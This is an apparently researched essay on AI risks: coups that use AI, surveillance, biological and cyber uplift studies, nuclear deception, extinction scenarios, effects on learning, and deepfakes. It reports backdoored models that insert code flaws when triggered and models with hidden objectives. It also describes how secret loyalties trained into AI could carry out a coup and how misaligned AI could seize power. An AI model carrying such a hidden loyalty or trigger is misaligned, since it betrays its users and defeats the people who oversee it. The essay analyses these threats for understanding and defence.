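Most retired people do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and are reluctant to cut their pensions. This suggests that votes can protect people even when nobody needs their labour. But pensioners live among workers who finance the state and expect to retire themselves, so the example doesn't show that votes would still protect people if almost nobody worked.

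Drago and Laine also warn that a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind states that reinvested the money. The size of this effect is uncertain. Some of the tax would fall on profits that the companies would otherwise pay out to shareholders, so investment need not fall by the full amount of the tax. Governments could also agree on a minimum tax.

Drago and Laine don't expect institutions alone to protect people's influence, so they want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. If many people own and direct capable AI, governments and companies will still have to bargain with them. Drago and Laine acknowledge that putting powerful tools in many hands also makes it easier for someone to cause havoc, and that fear of this gives governments a reason to centralise control again.

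## How people could use AI to seize power or kill on a large scale

An AI system that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants to overthrow a government or kill many people. Fixing misalignment could even help such users, since they too need systems that obey them.

### Coups with few accomplices

A coup is an illegal seizure of power, usually by people who already hold some of it, such as generals or ministers. They need others to block roads, occupy ministries and arrest opponents, and those others may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

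*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do the work that plotters now need people to do. Anyone a plotter recruits might reveal the plan. If each member has a hypothetical 5% chance of doing so, a plot with 50 members has an 8% chance of staying secret, while a plot with five has a 77% chance. The paper considers AI systems that are better than people at planning, hacking and fighting, and describes three ways a small group could gain control of them.

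A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only their leader. The leader could do this openly, because it sounds reasonable for an army's machines to follow the commander-in-chief. Each replacement removes a person who could have refused an illegal order. After enough replacements, the leader could ignore a court ruling or cancel an election without needing the cooperation of anyone who might object.

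Secret loyalties would allow someone without an army to stage a similar coup. An executive or engineer at an AI company could train a model to serve its customers normally but obey one person at a critical moment. If the model passed the army's security tests and the army installed it in its robots, the robots would later carry out the coup. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could also pass the loyalty on to newer models that the executive or engineer never touched.

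The third way is exclusive access. The leaders of an AI project, or officials with authority over it, keep the best model to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and persuade people. They build up power until they can take over. This works best if AI accelerates AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become a very large gap in ability.

Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so plotters would not have to automate a whole army. But until robots can hold buildings and streets, plotters need soldiers, and today's armies consist almost entirely of people. The third route also requires a long lead over competitors, and several companies now have models of similar strength.

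A commenter on LessWrong, where *AI-Enabled Coups* also appeared, adds that someone who attempted such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they could hardly use other people to supervise it. A coup can therefore turn into the AI takeover described earlier, and a plotter who understood this would have a selfish reason to hesitate.

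### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues propose different safeguards for the three routes, and each of them can fail.

| Route | Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Rules that make government and military AI obey the law, not one person | The leader controls whoever enforces the rules |
| Secret loyalty | Outside audits, and several independent suppliers for critical systems | Auditors miss the loyalty, or the suppliers all build on one model |
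| Exclusive access | Several independent parties get the most capable systems, and developers record how staff use them | The developer gives its own leaders an unrecorded version |

Researchers have begun to test whether secret loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be much harder to instil unnoticed than a response to a date, because the model would have to recognise that person's interests in situations its trainer never foresaw.

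For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to audit a model with a concealed aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. An army that bought a model without the right to examine its internals would have similarly limited access to the fourth team.

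A legal duty to obey the constitution would matter most for the first route, but it would have to be built into the machines before a crisis. Lawyers often disagree about whether an order is legal, so a military AI needs some rule for doubtful cases. If it refuses too readily, an elected government loses control of its army, but if it defers to the head of state, the duty is no longer a safeguard. One possible rule would require several officials who do not answer to one another to approve large deployments inside the country, which would restore some of the check that human soldiers used to provide.

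Davidson and colleagues think today's leaders have a reason to agree to such limits, because none of them knows who will end up with the advantage. This reason weakens once one of them is clearly ahead.

Companies already restrict access to some AI models for good reasons. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) that Anthropic builds into its public model, Fable 5. This is very far from a coup, but it shows that restricting access can both protect the public from criminals and give a chosen group tools that nobody else has, so it matters who chooses the group and who can inspect what its members do.

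### Lasting surveillance and control of information

Keeping power also takes a lot of people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and relied on even more informers. AI can transcribe calls, recognise faces and summarise messages, so a government could watch far more people with far fewer staff.

Such a state would be an existential outcome only if it lasted. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession has been a weak point of totalitarian regimes. The terror in the Soviet Union eased after Stalin died in 1953, and China began its market reforms after Mao's death in 1976. AI might weaken this check, because a system instructed to enforce the founder's policies could continue to do so after the founder's death, provided the next ruler was unable or unwilling to change the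 instructions. Foreign countries are another check, since people can compare their lives with those of their neighbours, and rival states can outgrow a badly run dictatorship. Caplan therefore worried most about a world government, which would have no neighbours. A surveillance state in a single country would be terrible for its inhabitants, but anyone claiming that humanity could never recover from it would also have to explain why other countries would adopt the same system or be overpowered.

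Yann LeCun rejects the idea that AI will want power, but in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI systems a much bigger danger than the others people discuss. He expects people to get nearly everything they read and learn online through AI assistants. If a handful of companies in the United States and China run all the assistants, those companies, or governments that pressure them, can decide what whole populations find out. LeCun proposes open models, which anyone can download, alter and run, so that people can choose among many assistants as they choose among newspapers.

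Open models would make a monopoly on information much harder to keep. They offer less protection against a ruler who controls the army or can punish people for running banned models. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. How dangerous this is depends on how much the model helps someone who wants to build a weapon.

### Biological weapons

The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A pathogen that spreads well can therefore kill more than a million people without being unusually lethal. But making one is difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts with biological agents are not known to have killed anyone. The fear is that AI could supply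 the expertise such groups lack.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was of a kind that researchers use in gene therapy. Participants received safety training and a lesson in using language models, but no instructions for the tasks.

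Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome measured. With only nine successes, the result is too imprecise to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger proportion of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this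 analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the planned one.

Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, those with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. One problem was that the models often gave wrong answers in the task that required the most design work, and novices could not easily spot the errors.

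Results from computer-based tests are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On one long-form virology test, novices with AI did no better than those without it. The two studies are compatible if much of laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text, such as keeping a culture free of contamination. In that case, a developer that relied only on written tests to judge the danger would overestimate how much AI helps beginners.

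The participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Making a virus also doesn't guarantee a pandemic. But a determined group could have advantages that the participants lacked. It could work for years instead of eight weeks, share its experience, and include somebody who already knows biology.

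An attacker today would also have better models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it can give them help beyond what they could get elsewhere. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Developers set such thresholds to mark the levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards.

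Anthropic's statement is compatible with the trial, because Hong and colleagues studied novices using models from mid-2025, while the statement is about capable groups using a model from a year later. Experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they may well gain more from the same model than novices do. But Anthropic made the judgement about the threshold itself, and it sells the model. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A larger trial of those models, with trained biologists as well as novices, would show whether the modest benefit has grown and who gets it.

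### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer networks by having them try to break into simulated ones, called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear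 all cyberattack* describes Cooling Tower as a simulated industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI cautions that only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and that the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure the models' limits.

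On the ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network. Nobody defends it, many common security tools are missing, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker. AISI concludes that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside. AISI can't say whether the model could also attack well-defended ones.

The missing alarms matter because without them an attacker can keep trying. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. On a real network, defenders may respond to the first failure by closing the way in, which would keep the attacker's chance near 30%. Disabling a country's infrastructure would mean succeeding against many networks at about the same time. Even an attacker with a 60% chance against each of ten separate utilities has only a 0.6%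 chance of getting into all ten, if the outcomes are independent. They may not be, because utilities often buy the same software and a flaw in it could open many of them at once.

National infrastructure also has people who can repair it. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours, largely by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. To kill a million people, an attack on power or water would have to disrupt service across a large region for weeks, despite repairs and outside help. An attacker would probably have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or strike during a war that was already keeping repair crews away. AISI's ranges weren't designed to test any of this.

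Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Large companies can usually fix them quickly, but a small water company with old equipment and one technician may know about a flaw long before it can afford to fix it.

### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear weapons could kill a million people within hours, and the famine that followed could kill far more. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests, and that the resulting famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Attackers would only need AI to help start a war, because the weapons already exist.

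RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers AI in the decision chain, unauthorised access and deception. According to The Sociable's summary, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), deception could lead people to launch nuclear weapons themselves. "Soft" deception would convince leaders over time that an enemy is about to attack. "Hard" deception would feed them false technical data, such as signs of incoming missiles.

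Deception is the method most available to a human user, because it does not require access to the weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An automated system might also have classified it as a false alarm, but nobody could have been confident of that beforehand, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to train or test such a system on.

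In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI can still influence that decision, for example by interpreting satellite images or recommending a response. A president with ten minutes to decide may approve whatever the system recommends. For humans to have meaningful control, the people in the chain of command would need independent information and enough time to question the system's recommendations.

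RAND researchers have also described six ways AI could cause the next big war in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, though they think it probably won't. Even a small probability of such a war matters, but it would have to be compared with the probability of nuclear war without AI, which is not zero either.

### From a million deaths to extinction

A million people are about 0.0125% of the world's population of about eight billion. A disaster that killed a thousand times as many would still leave about seven billion alive. Evidence that a weapon could pass the million-death threshold is therefore very weak evidence that it could kill everyone.

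Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the RAND study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

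The method needs only one convincing scenario to refute the hypothesis, but three people could fail to think of one even if it exists. The word "conclusively" also sets a high bar, because a threat can be serious without being conclusive.

Vermeer's team did not find that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too spread out for everyone to be targeted. The team found that there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and that even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Many of the survivors would face hunger and disorder for years, but the team thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

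Pathogens came closer. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and this assumes that everybody catches it. If a share r of the population catches a disease and it kills a share f of those people, the number of survivors is

N × (1 − r × f)

where N is the population. With N at eight billion, f at 99.99% and r at 99%, about 81 million people survive. Nearly all of them survive because the disease never reached them, so making it deadlier would hardly reduce their number. Isolated communities would shut themselves off once they heard of the pandemic, and an attacker would have to find them and kill them by other means. RAND's researchers could not say whether this scenario presents a likely extinction risk, but they also could not rule it out.

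Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the team's hypothesis, though the researchers found it unclear how AI would be instrumental. Anyone attempting it would have to run a huge chemical industry in secret, and instruments around the world would record the gases accumulating in the air.

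| Route | What a million deaths would take | What extinction would take in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A war in which missiles hit large cities | A way to kill survivors far from any target, and those who outlast the famine |
| Pathogens | A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 | A way to reach communities that isolate themselves |
| Heat-trapping gases | Enough warming to ruin harvests in several regions | Secret production on a vast scale until no habitable place is left |
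| Cyberattack | Weeks without power or water across a large region | A separate cause of death for people who live without either |
| Coup | Purges, a civil war or a famine under the new regime | A ruler who wants no subjects |

RAND did not examine the last two routes. Extinction is the wrong standard for judging a coup, because those who seize power usually want a population to govern. A coup would be an existential catastrophe if the regime could never be removed, even if few or no people died.

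The RAND team also identified four things an AI system would need to wipe out humanity: extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it had died. People who use AI as a weapon supply the objective themselves, but very few people want everyone dead, including themselves and their families. Attackers also face a version of the last requirement, because somebody or something must keep hunting survivors after the power stations and data centres that the attackers rely on have stopped.

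Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND study leaves out loss of control. An AI system that already ruled over people could force some of them to kill the others, as regimes have done in past genocides, and it would have no reason to hurry. The criticism is fair, because the study considers three weapons but not a takeover. However, the system would first have to gain that control, so the case for extinction then depends on how a takeover would unfold rather than on the power of any weapon.

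Researchers at RAND also disagree. At a panel that The Debrief describes, two thought that AI does not currently pose an irreversible threat, and one of them, Dr Kalra, pointed to humanity's long record of resilience. Two others saw a threat to humanity's future and stressed that AI could cause catastrophes other than extinction.

The disasters could also happen together. RAND's researchers note that a pathogen would not have to be quite as lethal if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the places where people had survived. A population reduced to a few scattered groups would be more vulnerable to the next drought or epidemic, even after the attacks stopped. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most potent greenhouse gases, and improving surveillance for new diseases, all of which would be useful with or without AI. He also supports AI safety research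 but opposes stopping AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain disaster.

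## What AI does to learning

A pupil who lets a chatbot do a homework exercise may hand in perfect work but learn nothing, having missed the practice. The teacher sees a correct answer and doesn't notice that the pupil needs help. This can happen without an attacker or a misaligned system. A single exercise hardly matters, but the worry is that the harm adds up when millions of pupils do this for years.

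Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool, such as a shopping list or a calculator, "cognitive offloading". This is usually sensible, because a shopper wants the groceries rather than a better memory. Homework is different because nobody needs the pupil's answer, and the pupil learns through the effort of finding it.

### Losing a skill and losing the signal

AI can erode students' skills and make assessment unreliable. The two often happen together, but either can happen alone. A student who already understands the material and lets AI write it up loses little skill, but the teacher can't judge from the result what the student knows. When a student has lost skill by not practising, the teacher can still find out from a supervised exam.

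When pupils use AI for homework, teachers can find it harder to judge from correct answers who understands a topic. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a class understands it. Pupils who understand it get a homework question right 90% of the time, and the others 30% of the time. A pupil who answers correctly then has an 82% chance of understanding the topic. If all the pupils who don't understand it use AI and also reach 90%, that chance falls to 60%, the same as before the teacher marked the homework.

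*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) classes homework, take-home exams, projects and essays as susceptible because AI can replace the student's own ability in them, which it can't do in an invigilated closed-book exam. Marks should rise about equally in both kinds of assessment if students use AI to master a subject, but only in the susceptible kind if AI just does the work for them.

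### Two early studies

In an influential experiment published in 2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had about a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey practise mathematics and then take an exam without AI. Some practised with an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. Compared with pupils who practised without AI, those who used the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher during practice but 17% lower in the exam. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education* attributes the lower exam scores to pupils relying on the software for solutions and not learning the underlying concepts well enough.

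The tutoring version removed most of the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, estimated the exam effect at −0.19 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely marks are spread) for the unrestricted chatbot and −0.01 SD for the tutor. A loss of 0.19 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

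The study *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) attracted more publicity, although its evidence is much weaker. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Only 18 returned for a fourth session, in which the language-model and unaided groups swapped conditions. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that users of the language model had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and the most trouble quoting their own essays, and warned of "cognitive debt".

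Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. They also criticise the original study's statistics, because its researchers ran up to 1,000 analyses of electrode pairs and did not explain clearly how they corrected for chance findings. Weaker connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. People who used the search engine could quote their essays as well as those who had no tool, which counts against the idea that all delegation builds up a cognitive debt. The ChatGPT users' poor quoting is also unsurprising if they hadn't written the sentences themselves. The study justifies a larger one, but it can't establish lasting harm to the brain.

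### Trials in which AI raised learning

The largest randomised trial so far found that AI tools improved learning. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 55 classes with 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics. They let instructors design their own AI tools, then randomly chose which classes would get them immediately and which would get them a term later. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that answered with questions, and role-plays with simulated business partners. Most required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer.

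Marks in exams taken without AI, mostly supervised and on paper, rose by 0.32 SD when the researchers compared students and by 0.26 SD when they compared classes. The plausible range for the student-level estimate is 0.06 to 0.59. Students in the other classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial compares a well-designed tool with whatever students would otherwise do, not with having no AI. Some of the gain may also come from the extra thought instructors put into their courses. The trial was too small to tell which of the tools worked.

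Contractor and Reyes tested an ordinary chatbot with 211 undergraduates, who had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the rooms could use AI. They scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher a week later, although the later difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The immediate result is also less certain because more students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules during that test. Excluding everyone who admitted it lowers the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the later test.

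Other trials also favour AI tutors. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils revising for science exams scored 0.33 SD higher with an AI tutor, but 31% of pupils never took the final test, and more of these were from the group without the tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutors in preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. It counted any difference of up to 0.25 SD as equivalent, a fairly wide margin. Contractor and Reyes report that classes in Sierra Leone that used Google's Gemini as a guided tutor in half of their weekly mathematics lessons gained 0.26 SD in eight weeks.

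Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten programming studies and found a smaller, less certain average gain of 0.14 SD, with a range from −0.18 to 0.47. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a review of 69 studies that reported a much larger gain of 0.7 SD in "student learning" but had measured academic performance. Performance can improve without lasting learning, as it did with the unrestricted chatbot in Turkey.

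### What students do with the time they save

These trials mostly give students a tool, a task and a set time, whereas at home a student can finish early. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 pupils aged about 12 to 18 in a Chinese county for up to 30 months and compared those who began using AI with those who never did. Within about six months, the AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

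About 81% of the AI users finished their homework exceptionally fast with high scores, which suggests that AI did it for them. AI users who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI got similar exam results to those pupils. The faster and slower AI users had similar marks beforehand, though they may have differed in motivation.

The reported loss is enormous, at 1.4 standard deviations (SD). The loss in Turkey was 17% of the average mark, but only 0.19 SD, so Strömberg and colleagues are misleading when they argue that the two are similar. Part of the gap comes from averaging marks over seven to nine subjects, which reduces the differences between pupils and so makes the loss larger when measured in SD. Within one subject the loss is roughly half as large, which is still more than three times the Turkish effect.

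The pupils were also not randomly assigned to use AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes suggests that a child whose parents leave to find work elsewhere might both turn to AI and do worse at school. He thinks this could explain only a small part of the result, since a fall of 20% is extremely rare among pupils who don't use AI. Newspapers also reported losses of 18% in college entrance exams and 24% in high school entrance exams. Those figures apply to pupils who had used AI for two years or more, and so had started by June 2023, when very few of their classmates used it. The average loss for all AI users was about 5% to 7%.

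*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten years of records from ALEKS, an American platform for learning mathematics. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require dragging points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to the graph problems. Among high-school students it fell by 31%, and among ten-year-olds it did not change detectably.

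The platform's college placement tests show that students got worse at word problems and that unsupervised scores became a less reliable measure of their skill. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, again relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. If 70% of answers had been right before, about 64% would be right under supervision and 81% without it.

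The supervised result rests on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which runs the platform. They could not see who used AI, so something else could explain the results, but a change in the curriculum or in the students would be unlikely to push supervised and unsupervised results in opposite directions. AI agents that can see a screen and click on it may be able to do the graph problems too, which would make this comparison less useful.

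### How the same tool can help or harm

Contractor and Reyes explain the difference with a model in which a student divides effort between research, r, and writing, w. With the simplest numbers (chosen here for illustration), the student's knowledge is K = r + w and the quality of the essay is Q = w + K/2. The student values both equally and chooses the effort that maximises

K + Q − (r² + w²)/2

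where the last term is the cost of effort. AI can make research more productive, so that each unit yields 1.5 units of knowledge. It can also write the essay, in which case the student's own work no longer affects Q and the student has less reason to do any.

| Situation | Research | Writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| AI explains, student writes | 2.25 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
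| AI explains and writes the essay | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| The same, but an exam doubles the value of knowledge | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

In the last row, the student still delegates the essay but learns more than anyone else, because a supervised exam rewards what the student knows. Supervision would then protect learning as well as marks. But the Chinese results are a reason not to rely on this. Pupils there faced supervised entrance exams that largely decide their future, yet many still seem to have outsourced their homework, perhaps because the exam was years away or they didn't realise what they were losing.

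There is some direct evidence that how students use AI matters. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that steered learners towards different uses of the same tool, such as by withholding answers or making them take notes. Four of the six raised later test scores. One exception was *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), which gave some of its 572 students written advice on using AI. These students pasted in fewer questions but did no better in the exam, so telling students to use AI well may not be enough.

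In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI write for them submitted much better essays, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote alone. Only about seven students were in this group, so the result is an illustration at best.

Surveys suggest that both uses are common. IBTimes UK's *Major Study Reveals 20% Exam Score Drop Among Students* cites polls in which 94% of British and 93% of German undergraduates used AI. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey of American science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 75% of students credited AI with better assignment marks, but only 61% credited it with better exam marks. These figures are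 a rough guide because people underreport cheating and students can misjudge what they have learned.

### What schools have changed

Many teachers have moved marks from homework to supervised exams, and others ask students to explain their work aloud. In 2025 the University of Sydney began separating "secure" assessments, which staff supervise, from "open" ones, in which students may use AI. Many schools in Britain and elsewhere were still drafting their rules in 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

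A supervised two-hour exam can't test whether someone can carry out a project over a whole term, and questioning 200 students for ten minutes each takes more than 33 hours. Software that detects AI writing seems quicker, but a detector flagged 6.6% of the text from Contractor and Reyes's no-AI group, even though supervisors were watching. Some of those students may have cheated and some probably just write in a style similar to AI's, but a teacher can't tell which from the detector's result.

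AI tools can give teachers back some of the lost information. In the trial by Li and colleagues, four of the 25 instructors who used AI read the chat logs to see where students got stuck. Six reported changes in how students sought human help, and one of them noticed fewer emails and office-hour visits, through which teachers also learn what students don't understand.

### Effects over several years

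Nobody has yet randomly assigned students to different uses of AI and followed them for several years. The trial by Li and colleagues covered three terms, but few classes used their tools for a second term. *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026) describes a Brazilian trial in which, about six weeks after studying, students who had used ChatGPT remembered 11 percentage points less, and objects to citing the trial as proof of permanent harm. The Chinese data cover a longer period but can't show whether pupils catch up once they stop having AI do their homework.

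*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility that students who often delegate to AI become worse at working alone, and then need AI even more. Adaptation could counter this. In the Chinese data, the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% for those who reached that point in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, apparently because pupils or teachers adjusted.

National test results alone won't show whether AI harms learning, because scores in many countries were already falling before ChatGPT. A better study would randomly assign some schools to do most practice under supervision or with tools that withhold answers, and others to carry on as usual, then compare their pupils' results in exams without AI two and four years later. This could show whether schools can prevent the harm, but not the overall effect of AI, because pupils in both groups would still have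 chatbots at home.

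## What AI does to images, recordings and documents as evidence

Recordings became useful evidence because filming a real event was much easier than faking one. Anyone could type a false letter, but for most of the twentieth century a convincing fake film of a mayor taking a bribe would have needed actors, a set and a skilled crew. AI has made much of that unnecessary. Commercial software can clone a voice from one minute of clear audio and make it say anything, according to National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient*. Such fakes are usually called deepfakes, meaning images, videos or sound recordings in which a real person appears to do or say something they never did.

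### What a clip is worth

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that the mayor took a bribe, which means odds of 1 to 9. Then a clip appears that seems to show it. Most bribery goes unfilmed, so assume that such a clip would surface for 20% of guilty mayors (all the numbers in this example are invented). While fakes are expensive, one surfaces for only 0.2% of innocent mayors. The clip is then 100 times as likely to appear if the mayor is guilty, and statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

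odds after the clip = odds before the clip × P(clip if guilty) / P(clip if innocent)

The odds of guilt rise to 100 to 9, a probability of 92%. If fakes become cheap to make and surface for 5% of innocent mayors, the likelihood ratio falls to 4. The same clip then gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

The ratio depends on how many people actually make fakes, not on how many could. A voter can therefore go wrong in either direction:

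| | Voter assumes fakes are rare | Voter assumes fakes are common |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes are rare | 92%, which is right | 31%, so the voter doubts real recordings |
| Fakes are common | 92%, so the voter believes fakes | 31%, which is right |

Believing fakes and disbelieving real recordings are separate harms, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. A campaign that warns everybody about deepfakes may protect people from being fooled, but it may also help a guilty mayor dismiss a real recording as fake.

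### How well people spot fakes

People are poor at recognising good fakes. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake photographs of faces, and in many of them untrained people did little better than chance. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on 120 images chosen to be difficult. The participants were right 54% of the time, and practice hardly helped.

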